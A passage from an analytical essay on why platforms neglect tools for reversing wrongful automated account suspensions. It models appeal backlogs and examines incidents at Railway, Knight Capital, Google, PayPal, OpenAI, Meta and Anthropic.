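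Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, reach a result that favours waiting even more. In their model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system, but at first knows none of them. The attacker sees how the budget is divided before choosing a route, and the defender learns that a route exists only after it is attacked. After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget to the routes just used but keeps some on the others.

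The learning defender is compared with a rival defender who knows the whole system in advance and chooses the best fixed division of the budget. Over many rounds, the attacker's average profit against the learner comes as close as you like to the profit against the rival. The guaranteed gap shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of attacks, so halving it takes about four times as many. The learner can do better than the rival when the rival has misjudged what attackers want.

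Barth and colleagues write that reactive defence requires that no single attack be catastrophic, that the defender can move the budget around without penalty, and that the defender can observe past attacks. They call it "ill-suited" to catastrophic attacks because the defender has no next round in which to use what it has learned.

### Where the case for waiting breaks down

A marketplace has many chances to learn from small mistakes it makes every day, but few to learn from a large failure that happens once every few years and may close the company. Mistakes are also harder to detect than either model assumes, because many wrongly suspended sellers never complain. And wrong suspensions aren't aimed at the weakest point, as an attack would be, so the company can't count on discovering its worst rule first.

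Both models also measure success by what happens to the defender or the attacker, and neither requires anyone to restore a victim. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that they ignore the public costs of poor security and that a policy response may still be necessary. Waiting can be the best strategy for the company even when a series of sellers is harmed by the mistakes it learns from.

The case for waiting is weakest for anything the company has to record before an incident, such as the earlier state of each account, so it makes sense to split the $30,000. Suppose $3,000 of it would pay for a proper log of earlier states, and the log would cut the company's own loss in an incident from $100,000 to $40,000. With a 10% chance of an incident, the log saves $6,000 on average, or about $3,800 after allowing for the chance that the company closes first. That is more than the log costs, so founders who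 care only about the company's money should pay for it now, even if they leave the other $27,000 for later.

### Fraudsters who appeal

Some companies hesitate to offer appeals because fraudsters will use them. Professional fraudsters get more practice at persuading support staff than honest customers do, and a detailed explanation of a suspension can show them which rule to avoid triggering next time.

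On an average day the marketplace suspends 99 honest users and 90 abusers. If all of them appeal and a reviewer decides nine cases in ten correctly, about 89 honest users and nine abusers get their accounts back. If the abusers are more persuasive and fool the reviewer three times in ten, 27 of them return. For T-shirt spam, restoring the honest users is easily worth letting those abusers back in, since the company can suspend a spammer again the next day.

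At a payment company, by contrast, each returning fraudster might steal $20,000 before the company notices. Nine of them would then cost it $180,000, while the 89 honest users, at $300 each, would have lost about $27,000. Such a company has a sound reason to review appeals slowly and ask for more evidence of identity. But the example exaggerates the danger because it assumes every abuser appeals, and TSPA notes that deliberate abusers seldom do.

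Fear of fraud is also irrelevant to most of the tools for reversing decisions. Outsiders can't start a bulk restore or an override, and a log of earlier states doesn't help them argue against a decision. The need to keep detection rules secret may justify sending users a vague notice, but not leaving their appeals unread.

### Competition as a rival explanation

Many founders may never weigh the tradeoffs described above. They may neglect to build a way to undo decisions simply because a competitor is about to launch and nobody has time to think about it. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in small firms reported something similar about checking models for bias.

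Hospitals provide some evidence for this view. Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012) compared about 200 reported data breaches across American hospital markets from 2006 to 2011 in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?* They found more breaches where competition was stronger. Going from five equally large hospitals to four was associated with about 25% fewer breaches. They suggest that competing hospitals spend on what patients can see, such as clinical care and comfort, and save on data protection, which patients can't see.

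The study shows a correlation. Gaynor and colleagues controlled for the number of beds, but a market with more separate hospitals may still have more places for a breach to occur. Even so, the explanation applies well to a marketplace. A seller choosing where to open a shop can compare fees and visitor numbers, but she finds out how good the appeals process is only after the company suspends her.

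Large AI companies may have a similar problem. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) examines Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition can deprive formal oversight of influence without removing it. For instance, reviewers may lack the power to stop a launch, or a shorter development cycle may leave them no time to examine it. The study relies on public documents and reports about four companies that all compete fiercely, so it can't show that they would have behaved better with fewer rivals. Still, it makes a lack of staff less plausible as the only explanation for the neglect.

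Competition can also push companies to invest more in fixing mistakes. In an earlier version of their model, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a second software company. The company whose product customers valued more released it earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but also invested more in patching. If sellers can easily move to another marketplace after a public failure, L rises, which gives the startup more reason to build a way to undo decisions.

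The two explanations also overlap. If a two-month delay would lose the marketplace $50,000 worth of customers to a rival, building really costs $80,000 rather than $30,000, and a founder who feels too rushed to build is responding to that cost without calculating it. At $80,000, building is still worthwhile for everyone together in the original example, where waiting costs $106,000, but not once the chance that the marketplace closes first reduces the cost of waiting to $67,000.

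The two explanations lead to different predictions. If startups neglect undo tools because of who bears the losses, a startup should build good tools for errors that hurt the company, such as lost customer data, and poor ones for errors that hurt suspended users, however many rivals it has. If the rush to compete causes the neglect, both kinds of tools should come late and improve once the company is secure. The evidence from Texas drillers supports the first explanation. The insurance rule changed who paid for the damage while the companies went on selling the same oil and gas, and the small drillers' record improved. This doesn't prove that founders weigh these losses themselves, since insurers did much of that for the Texas drillers.

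## How wrong actions outpace their correction

Suppose the marketplace's founders build the easiest part of a reversal path, an appeal form, and link to it in every suspension notice. Each day the pipeline suspends 99 honest users and 90 abusers. Now 40 of the honest users and 18 of the abusers appeal, for a total of 58 a day, whereas only five people a day wrote in before. One founder sets aside an hour a day for appeals and, at ten minutes each, resolves six.

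The queue then grows by 52 appeals a day. If *a* appeals arrive each day and reviewers resolve *r* of them, the number waiting after *t* days is

(a − r) × t,

as long as *a* is larger than *r*. After 30 days 1,560 appeals are waiting, which is 260 days' work for the founder. Someone who appeals that day and waits their turn will hear back more than eight months later. Every further day adds almost nine days to the wait, because the founder needs that long to deal with the 52 appeals left over from it.

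About four of the six appeals the founder resolves each day come from honest users. Over the month, even if every decision is right, the founder reinstates about 124 of the 2,970 people the pipeline wrongly suspended. Another 1,076 are still in the queue, and 1,770 never appealed. Better sorting would help little, because a founder who could spot the honest appeals at a glance would reinstate six people a day instead of four, while the pipeline wrongly suspended another 99.

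Hiring helps much more. A full-time reviewer with seven hours a day for cases can resolve 42.

| Who reviews | Appeals resolved a day | Waiting after 30 days | Wait for someone who appeals on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One founder, an hour a day | 6 | 1,560 | 260 days |
| The founder and one full-time reviewer | 48 | 300 | about 6 days |
| Two full-time reviewers | 84 | few or none | a day or so |

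The first hire accounts for most of the improvement, but the queue still grows by ten appeals a day, and after a year the wait is 76 days. Resolving exactly 58 a day, the average number that arrive, wouldn't quite be enough either, because appeals arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save spare hours from a quiet day for a busy one.

Software that queues messages for processing has the same problem. Amazon's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* explains that these systems are fast while the queue is short, but once messages arrive faster than the system can process them, delays grow and can last long after the original problem is over. A system that stops for an hour needs double its normal capacity for the next hour to catch up. If traffic runs at ten times capacity for 30 minutes, the backlog takes 300 minutes to clear. The marketplace would recover slowly too. If the founders hired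 two reviewers on day 30, only 26 of the 84 appeals resolved each day would come out of the backlog, so clearing it would take 60 days.

Some of Amazon's remedies don't suit appeals. Its engineers sometimes process the newest messages first, because customers care most about fresh data. With 58 new appeals arriving each day, a founder who did this would answer six promptly and never reach the other 52. Amazon can also delete old messages when a later update replaces them, but no later message replaces a seller's unanswered appeal.

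The founder could also clear the queue in an afternoon by granting every appeal. That would bring back 1,076 honest users and 484 abusers. This is probably better than making everyone wait 260 days if the abuse is T-shirt spam, but not if it is payment fraud.

### One bad rule

So far the errors have arrived at a steady rate. Now suppose an engineer releases a new version of the spam rule, and it suspends 5,000 accounts in an hour, more or less at random. Of these, 4,950 belong to honest users and 50 to abusers. If people appeal at the usual rates, 2,010 new appeals arrive, which is another 335 days' work for the founder. Every minute that nobody notices the problem, the rule suspends about 83 more accounts, which would take the founder two weeks to review.

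Case-by-case review also does nothing for the 2,950 honest users who don't appeal. A bulk restore would reinstate every account this version of the rule suspended, including theirs. The engineer can then run the previous version of the pipeline on the same 5,000 accounts. At its usual error rates, it would suspend 45 of the 50 abusers again, along with about 50 honest users. About 4,900 honest users would have their accounts back within about a day.

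The log has to record the version of the rule as well as its name. Otherwise the engineer can't separate the suspensions made during the bad hour from months of mostly correct ones made under earlier versions, and would have to reverse them all or go back to reading cases.

Railway, a startup that runs other companies' software on its servers, detected a new kind of abuse on 11 February 2026 and released anti-fraud rules in response (Over, *Incident Report*, 2026). The rules stopped legitimate customers' programs and databases and kept them from restarting. Railway was introducing the rules in stages, and they affected less than 3% of its fleet. It began restoring access after receiving reports of the problem.

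One of those customers was Atuin, which syncs its users' data through its servers and had moved to Railway about two months earlier. Its service was down for about two hours, its longest outage in roughly five years, because its software shut down and did not come back up (Atuin, 2026). Lifting the block did not restart everything. In the forum thread *Deployment Crashed* (abdulrehmanjr, 2026), Railway's support staff told a customer that the control panel had failed to show which programs had stopped and that some might need to be redeployed, or started afresh.

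A hurried bulk reversal can also make things worse, as it did in 2012 at Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to a technician who forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that no longer worked properly. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

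When trading began, the server kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. Engineers searching for the cause removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the old function started running on those servers too. In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

The engineers had gone back to an earlier version without knowing whether it still worked. Someone who reverts a suspension rule could make the same mistake if the rest of the pipeline has changed since. Knight had also had a warning ten months earlier, when another software error cost it nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that the firm had responded by changing the system involved without asking whether its other systems were safe.

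### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Few companies publish enough data for readers to compare their errors with their corrections. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and is far larger than the marketplace, publishes three numbers for each half-year. The figures for late 2024 come from Anthropic (2025), those for the following six months from its August 2025 update, those for late 2025 from Anthropic (2026), and the latest from its July 2026 update. The percentages below are calculated from these figures.

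| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturned share of appeals | Overturned share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

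In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the half-year before, and received nearly eight times as many appeals. The number it overturned rose about 25-fold. If a person spent ten minutes on each appeal, the roughly 2,200 that arrived each day would keep 52 reviewers busy, compared with seven in late 2025. (Anthropic doesn't say in these updates how it reviews appeals or how long it takes.)

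The 42,000 overturned bans are best treated as a minimum for the number of wrong bans. The owners of about 11 million banned accounts did not appeal, and some of those bans may also have been wrong. Reviewers may have rejected valid appeals too. Even the minimum is slightly uncertain, because a company can reinstate someone who did break a rule, either by mistake or to give them a second chance.

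If the 10.6% overturn rate applied to all 11.4 million bans, about 1.2 million would be errors. That estimate is probably too high because deliberate abusers seldom appeal. Based on the published numbers, the error rate could be well under 1% or several times higher.

The share of suspensions a company overturns is only a minimum for the share that are wrong, and the actual share can be much higher. The marketplace's founder reinstates about four honest users a day, so the company could report that it overturns only 2% of its suspensions, although 52% are wrong.

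A backlog also distorts the overturn rate. Those four reinstatements are 69% of the appeals the founder has decided but only 7% of the appeals received. Anthropic publishes how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned, but not how many appeals were still waiting at the end of June. If many were, the eventual overturn rate for that half-year will be higher than 10.6%. But some of the overturned bans may date from 2025, which would make the rate for new bans lower.

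Several things could explain the rise in bans, including a wider set of grounds for them. Until mid-2025, Anthropic cited only violations of its usage policy in its updates. It has since added violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. But the new wording already applied to the second half of 2025, when bans were still at 1.45 million, so the wider grounds can't explain the jump by themselves.

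Organised fraud is another possible cause. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a thriving grey market in access to American AI models, sold at 70–90% below the subscription price. SecurityBrief UK reports that resellers of access to Claude run networks of accounts and replace those that Anthropic bans, and that one network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. One reseller could therefore account for thousands of bans. But the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's accusation are only about 0.2% of the 11.4 million.

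Anthropic may also have gained many users or made its detection stricter. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic uses classifiers, which are versions of Claude trained or instructed to recognise particular violations, for both detection and enforcement. A new classifier or a lower threshold could lead to many more bans even if users' behaviour stayed the same.

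The share of bans that led to an appeal barely moved. It should have dropped sharply if nearly all of the extra bans had fallen on throwaway accounts whose owners didn't bother to appeal. Together with the higher overturn rate, this suggests that the extra bans also hit a good number of real customers. But fraudsters may have started appealing in bulk, and Anthropic may have made appeals easier or reviewed them more generously, in which case the higher overturn rate would partly reflect better correction. The three totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Outsiders would learn far more from a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed.

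### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

In all of these counts, a case is closed once the company reverses its decision. But three months after Railway's own faulty rules stopped customers' programs, an automated system suspended Railway's account, and recovering from the suspension took longer than getting the account back.

Railway rented some of its computers from Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026 an automated action by Google wrongly suspended Railway's account, along with many others, according to another *Incident Report* from Railway (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). The report dates the suspension to 22:20 UTC, but its timeline has Railway's monitoring detecting failures at 22:10 and staff identifying the suspension as the cause at 22:19. The earlier start is more plausible, because the failures can't have come before the suspension that caused them. Google restored access at 22:29, nine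 or 19 minutes after suspending the account, but Railway didn't declare the incident resolved until 07:58 the next morning, about nine and a half hours later.

When Railway regained access, its rented machines were still switched off and it couldn't reach its disks. The disks came back between 23:09 and 23:54, but the machines still couldn't do much because the network connecting them was down. They began to recover at about 01:30, and Railway was serving visitors' requests again at 01:38.

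Meanwhile the failure had spread to computers that Google didn't control. Railway also ran customers' programs on its own hardware and on machines rented from Amazon, and these programs kept running throughout. Visitors reached them through Railway's edge proxies, servers that look up where each program is running and forward requests to it. The proxies kept temporary copies of this information, which came from a system hosted on Google Cloud. The copies began to expire at 22:35, six minutes after Google had lifted the suspension. Visitors then got "not found" errors for programs that were working normally, and at the worst point nobody could reach anything on Railway.

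The restart caused more problems. Customers' updates had piled up during the outage, and Railway paused them so that they wouldn't all run at once and overwhelm its systems. The outage had also cleared stored data that Railway normally used to avoid repeated requests to GitHub, where many customers keep their code. Railway then sent GitHub so many requests that GitHub began limiting them at 02:47, which stopped some customers from logging in and blocked new builds of their software. Railway also lost its records of who had accepted its terms of service, so it had to ask customers to accept them again.

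According to Railway's status messages, copied in IsDown's *Railway Service Disruption* (2026), large business customers could release updates at 03:05 while everyone else's were still on hold. At 06:14 Railway announced that its services had fully recovered, but added that some programs might still need redeploying.

The error lasted less than 20 minutes if measured by how quickly Google reinstated the account. But restoring the disks and the network took another three hours, and Railway was still waiting for Google to confirm whether that delay was on Google's side. Railway then needed about four and a half more hours to bring its own services back.

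Railway's design caused part of the damage. The company had spread its databases over several Google data centres, which protects against broken machines. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* points out that this does not protect against the suspension of the account that pays for all of them. Railway's connections to Amazon and to its own hardware were of little use while the directory of programs depended on Google alone. Khanduri and De Arkland accept full responsibility for letting one supplier's action take down the whole platform.

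Railway had reasons to expect trouble. The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again* (2026) reports that in 2023 Railway's founder accused Google of automatically lowering Railway's computing limits. Railway moved to its own hardware in March 2025 but left its central database and programming interface with Google, because it considered this "well within our risk model". According to InfoQ, Railway admitted in February 2026 that its systems were so tightly connected that single failures spread. It began removing its dependence on Google only after the May outage.

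Google has not fully explained the suspension publicly. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Google had seen a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users beforehand. Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google did not contact individual customers before the suspension. Both accounts could be partly true if Google sent a general warning that never reached anyone at Railway who understood it.

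In 2018, Google abruptly suspended a customer that monitored wind turbines and solar plants in eight countries, and threatened to delete the project unless the customer resolved the problem within three business days. Google then promised changes to prevent this sort of mistake. 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support* (2018) reports that Google would stop automatic fraud suspensions for established customers who paid offline, delay them for established customers who paid online, and have a second person review the rest. Railway was spending about $2 million a month with Google in 2026, so its automatic suspension seems to conflict with those promises, unless Google had since changed the policy or didn't class this as a fraud case.

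Railway had an account manager at Google, whom it brought in 12 minutes after the first alarm. SSLMate, a much smaller customer, had to use the ordinary appeal route. In *Google suspended SSLMate's cloud account again*, its owner describes appealing on a Friday and receiving an automated email that Sunday saying Google had now suspended the company's access completely. Google reinstated most of SSLMate's projects on the Monday, shortly after the owner's post about the suspension reached the front page of Hacker News, a widely read technology forum.

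Google hadn't suspended Railway's customers, so they had nothing to appeal. Many had database backups but couldn't reach them while Railway's control panel and programming interface were offline, so they couldn't easily move their data elsewhere until Railway recovered. One customer said on Hacker News that it had made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud service because of the outage.

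## Account suspensions and the appeal routes added afterwards

When Google suspended Railway's account, Railway could at least call its account manager. Most people who lose an account have only the standard appeal route, which some companies have changed after a wave of complaints. PayPal is an early example, from when it was still a startup and long before modern AI.

### PayPal's frozen accounts

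PayPal began letting people send money by email in autumn 1999 and paid them $10 to join. According to Salon's *Losing faith in PayPal* (2001), PayPal had just over 10,000 users at the start of 2000 and a million by Easter. It had started with two customer service representatives and soon had a backlog of 100,000 emails. At ten minutes per email, the two representatives would have needed nearly 1,200 working days to answer them all.

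That spring, criminals used small programs to open accounts with stolen credit cards and false names. PayPal's technology couldn't distinguish their payments from legitimate ones, so the company froze the money of people who had accepted the payments, even if they didn't know anything was wrong. Stoney Brody, who bought gold for clients, told Salon that PayPal froze some of his deposits in November 2000 and sent him only a form letter. The following February it held back more than $20,000, although he had sent evidence that his customers had used their own cards. Peter Thiel, one of PayPal's founders, said he doubted that Brody was entirely innocent.

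PayPal had good reason to be strict. In a 2004 talk, *Coping with Fraud* (Stanford eCorner), a founder recalls that fraud was costing the company about $12 million a month in June 2000. Fraud was once so common that Visa had the right to stop PayPal from taking credit cards. Thiel told Salon that four competitors had closed because of fraud. PayPal attracted customers by making it easy to join, so it checked few of them at the start and had to catch criminals later.

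Customers who wanted their money back from PayPal had few options, and some sued in early 2002. Federal judge Fogel's *Order Denying Motions to Compel Individual Arbitration* summarised their allegations that August. They said that PayPal froze even undisputed money while it investigated, replied to emails with form letters and had no procedure for appealing the result. They also said that its number of users had grown 13-fold while its service staff had only doubled.

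The court never ruled on these allegations, but Fogel examined PayPal's user agreement and found that PayPal alone made the final decision in a dispute. A customer who disagreed could go to arbitration in Santa Clara County, California, but could not combine claims with other customers. The average payment was $55, so arbitration was hardly worth the time, and Fogel refused to make the plaintiffs use it.

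One plaintiff, Jeffrey Resnick, sold comic books on eBay. He said a thief got into his PayPal account, linked it to an email address with one more letter than his own, and used it to sell two computers that never arrived. PayPal then restricted Resnick's account. He pointed out the extra letter, but more than 45 days later he had heard nothing about the investigation.

The two sides agreed on a settlement in principle in November 2003. Scambusters' *Is the PayPal class action lawsuit and settlement real* (2004) reproduces the court's notice to customers. PayPal agreed to a court order requiring it to follow set procedures for limiting accounts, responding to affected customers and returning their money. It had already made these changes by July 2004, when the notice went out. PayPal also paid $9.25 million and agreed to return about $5.1 million from accounts it had limited for at least 180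 days.

PayPal settled more than three years after the first freezes, without acknowledging that any of the allegations were true. By then, according to PayPal (2004), it had more than 45 million accounts and belonged to eBay. The settlement cost less than the company had lost to fraud in June 2000 alone, so the founders' priorities made financial sense.

PayPal's history also helps explain why companies neglect ways to undo their decisions. If the rush to compete were the main reason, we would expect PayPal to have improved its appeals once its position was secure. The founder in the Stanford talk says fraud had wiped out PayPal's competitors, and customers who left when it began charging in 2000 came back because they had no other way to get paid online. PayPal was also hiring hundreds of people for a service centre in Omaha.

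Even so, customers sued over frozen accounts more than a year later. PayPal was losing money to fraud and had built excellent tools against it, but it had done much less about wrongful freezes, which cost its customers money. This fits the view that companies mainly fix the errors they pay for. However, the founder may have overstated PayPal's dominance, since eBay and Citibank had rival services.

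Complaints continued after the settlement. According to the Washington Attorney General's Office's *PayPal to clearly disclose customer rights and obligations*, PayPal paid 28 US states $1.7 million in 2006 to resolve concerns that included frozen funds. That agreement mostly required clearer information. In 2010, more customers sued over unexplained holds. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Final Approval* recounts that Fogel dismissed one group's claims in 2011 because the user agreement let PayPal place holds at its sole discretion and did not oblige it to explain them.

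PayPal settled anyway, for $4 million, and promised to tell customers who called why it had placed a hold, or that security requirements prevented it from saying (EcommerceBytes' *PayPal Agrees to Change Business Practices in Lawsuit Settlement*). Courthouse News' *Judge Approves $4M Deal Over Closed PayPal Accounts* reports that the judge who approved the deal in 2017 called the customers' claims weak. PayPal's promise came well over a decade after the first freezes.

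### Two kinds of suspension at Google

Google had far more money and staff than the young PayPal when it cut off some users of Antigravity, its AI coding app, in February 2026. These users had used their Antigravity logins to run outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on Google's models through their subscriptions. VentureBeat quotes Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind as writing that this had badly degraded the service for other users and that Google needed to stop it quickly.

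Google's detection seems to have been mostly right. The practice broke its terms of service, and many of the affected users openly said they had done it. They objected to how Google had treated them, and Mohan acknowledged that some had not known about the rule.

Google said it had cut off access only to Antigravity. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that some users also lost access to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding tool, and that others said they had lost their whole Google accounts. One posted an email from Google confirming the account loss, but it mentioned only a policy violation, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw was the reason.

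The bans began around 12–14 February. According to PiunikaWeb, people paying up to $250 a month got no warning email, no grace period and no obvious way to appeal. The error message did include an email address for people who thought Google had made a mistake. In the forum thread *Gemini Code Assist API 403 Error*, a paying user reports emailing that address and getting no answer.

Google could have protected other users and still warned the subscribers. It could evidently recognise the traffic from outside tools, so it could have slowed or blocked that traffic at once and told the subscribers why. That would have given them a chance to disconnect the tool before losing the service.

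By 28 February, about two weeks after the first bans, Google had posted a notice about restoring access, which RyanShook (2026) shared on Hacker News as *Addressing Antigravity Bans and Reinstating Access*. Infobae (2026) describes the new process as an automated reset and a recertification step, and says people who broke the rule again could be banned permanently. Google also announced a "system-wide automated unban" for everyone affected in the thread *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*

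The recertification form asked users to tick a box saying they understood the policy on outside tools. According to the post *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, it had no space for anything else. The form therefore suited someone who had used OpenClaw and was willing to stop. But a user Google had banned by mistake could only accept a rule they had never broken, and might then have a first violation on record.

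Another user, in a post titled *Appeal*, describes submitting the form and getting access back in three days, but Google then suspended the account again. The user had stopped using OpenClaw, assuming it had caused the first suspension, but later decided the cause was an extension that automatically sent messages to reset their usage quota. If so, a sentence in the original notice naming the prohibited activity might have prevented the second suspension. Such an explanation matters more when a user who guesses wrong could be banned permanently.

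The automated unban did not always last either. In *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, a user who had submitted the form several times without a reply got access back through the unban. Google then banned the account again on 1 April, this time for "abusive activity". (All these accounts come from the users themselves, and some of them may have broken the rules again.)

In November 2026 Google mistakenly suspended a developer known as Noah. Infobae reports that on 28 November he tried to reactivate a secondary account he hadn't used for a long time, to redeem a free trial. Google's systems treated this as suspicious and locked him out. The notice suggested that he had used automation or broken the rules about multiple accounts.

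From the beginning, the suspension notice let Noah appeal and download his data, which Google would not delete until 24 October 2027. This resembles the soft delete described earlier, with almost 11 months to correct the mistake. But he also posted a screenshot of the suspension on X, where it had 4.6 million views by 30 November. Staff at Google DeepMind intervened, and he had his account back within 17 hours.

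In *A Google account ban just went viral*, Sharma (2026) points out that most people in his situation have only the appeal form. Many developers had also wrongly taken the suspension as proof that using Google's AI tools could make them lose their email. In a second complaint that spread at the same time, Ed Andersen wrote that Google had frozen his payments account because he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone, and that the freeze stopped his advertising income and then his YouTube earnings.

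In a statement on 30 November, reproduced by NDTV Profit, Google called Noah's suspension a false positive from systems that look for hijacked or abused accounts. It said it would let more people restore their accounts by SMS verification (entering a code sent to their phone), starting the next day. SMS verification and appeals already existed, so Google was widening an existing route two days after the viral post.

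SMS verification suits a suspected hijacking, because a thief is less likely to have the owner's phone. It would have helped the Antigravity users little, since Google wasn't questioning who they were. According to the same statement, Google usually warns people who misuse its AI tools first, then disables only the service concerned. The users it banned in February reported getting no warning.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions

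On 5 June 2026 OpenAI wrongly suspended an unknown number of accounts and then restored them in bulk. Its status updates, copied in Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), begin at 13:26 UTC with an investigation into login problems. At 15:19 OpenAI said that it had suspended some accounts by mistake, and at 16:09 that everything had recovered.

This was too early. At 19:09 OpenAI said it had restored access but was still correcting subscriptions and credits, and at 21:19 it was finding more affected users. It closed the incident at 06:16 the next morning. Restoring access took less than six hours, and the remaining repairs took another 11. OpenAI did not give a cause.

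Users who appeal a suspension before a company restores accounts in bulk may not get their accounts back. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user, Madbaron (2026), describes appealing immediately and getting an automatic rejection before OpenAI announced its mistake. Madbaron says OpenAI then restored everyone who hadn't appealed. OpenAI's support staff wrote that they could not override or re-review a final appeal decision, and that this was especially frustrating for people who had appealed before the wider fix.

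An OpenAI employee replied that the company had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. (The employee dates the mass suspension to 5 July, presumably meaning 5 June.) Madbaron may therefore not have been among the people OpenAI banned by mistake. Even so, making appeal decisions final is a bad rule. If a company hasn't yet noticed that its software is at fault, a reviewer may reject a valid appeal because nothing looks wrong. A later bulk restore should cover everyone the fault affected, including people whose appeals were rejected.

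Complaints about wrongful bans rose again in the last week of June. In the forum thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, an OpenAI employee said the company was investigating. One user reported that their appeal was rejected within ten minutes. Another received an apology from OpenAI for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account, but found that the paid subscription had reverted to the free version. At about the same time, OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) reported a subscription error. OpenAI has not said whether the two problems were connected.

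Users complained of sudden bans again in November, five months after the mass suspension. The Russian article *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) describes a customer of about four years who said OpenAI had rejected one appeal within minutes and another in about a minute. The Chinese outlet IT之家's *曝 ChatGPT 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃* reports that OpenAI's support account directed one banned user to the link in the suspension email or the standard appeal form. People who wanted their accounts back still had to use the ordinary form. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the November bans were mistakes.

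### Meta's bans and automated appeals

The accusation behind a ban can be worse than losing the account. Since at least late 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users have said Meta banned them over false accusations of child sexual exploitation. They include a Pennsylvania gym owner, a Chicago teacher and an IT analyst who worried that the police might come to his door (CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*). The teacher said Meta denied his appeal within minutes. He and the analyst both paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that promises direct customer support, and said it didn't help.

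Meta has a strong reason to act quickly in these cases, because missing a real abuser can cause terrible harm. Critics have also accused it of doing too little to protect children. A low threshold for suspending accounts may therefore be justified, but Meta then needs a better way to correct false accusations.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely more on AI to decide which accounts broke its rules and to handle appeals. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) reports that Meta laid off thousands of staff some months later, including people who did this work. Also in March, Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for alleged fraud. Hanson had nearly a million followers and ran an English-teaching business with her husband. A week after she appealed, Meta told her that it would permanently delete her information and that she couldn't request another review.

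Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but got her accounts back only after the *New York Times* intervened.

Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts replied that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases are not evidence against the new tools, but the account owners still needed a working appeal.

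If the marketplace from earlier sections made 13% fewer wrongful suspensions and caught 10% more abusers, it would wrongly suspend 86 people a day instead of 99, and correctly suspend 99 abusers instead of 90. The share of suspended people who had done nothing wrong would fall from 52% to 46%, which is an improvement but still almost half.

Meta's actual error rate could be much lower than that, and it can't be calculated from either percentage. Roberts also doesn't appear to have said whether "mistakes" includes missed violations, or whether the comparison covers appeals. If the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, making about 15% more decisions would leave the total number of mistakes unchanged.

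In 2026, the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta funds to review some of its decisions, ruled on its first case about a disabled account. WMAR-2 News reports that the Board upheld the ban because the account contained severe threats of violence, but had "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts. The Board had received more than 750 public comments on the case and many other complaints from people who couldn't find out why Meta had banned them or how to get back in.

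It recommended that Meta tell users which rule they had broken, what the penalty was and whether an automated system was involved, and let them track their appeals. Meta had 60 days to respond and had not yet done so when WMAR-2 News published its report. On its account recovery site, Meta says it has updated its AI-powered recovery process to make appeals faster and more consistent. Users who are waiting may welcome that, but a consistent process can also reject the same kind of honest user every time.

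### When the same kind of system decides the appeal

Suppose that 40 of the marketplace's wrongly suspended users appeal, and that a reviewer who looks at each case afresh recognises nine in ten of the mistakes. The reviewer reinstates 36 people. If the company instead uses software that reads the same data as the original system and repeats 80% of its errors, 32 of the 40 appeals fail. If the software recognises nine in ten of the other eight mistakes, it reinstates about seven people.

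In general, if *n* wrongly suspended people appeal, the second system repeats a share *c* of the first system's errors, and it recognises a share *q* of the rest, the number it reinstates is

n × (1 − c) × q.

In this example, raising *q* from 90% to 100% would reinstate only one more person, while reducing *c* from 80% to 40% would reinstate about 14 more. A company that wants better appeals should therefore make them less like the original decision, for example by using new evidence or a different method.

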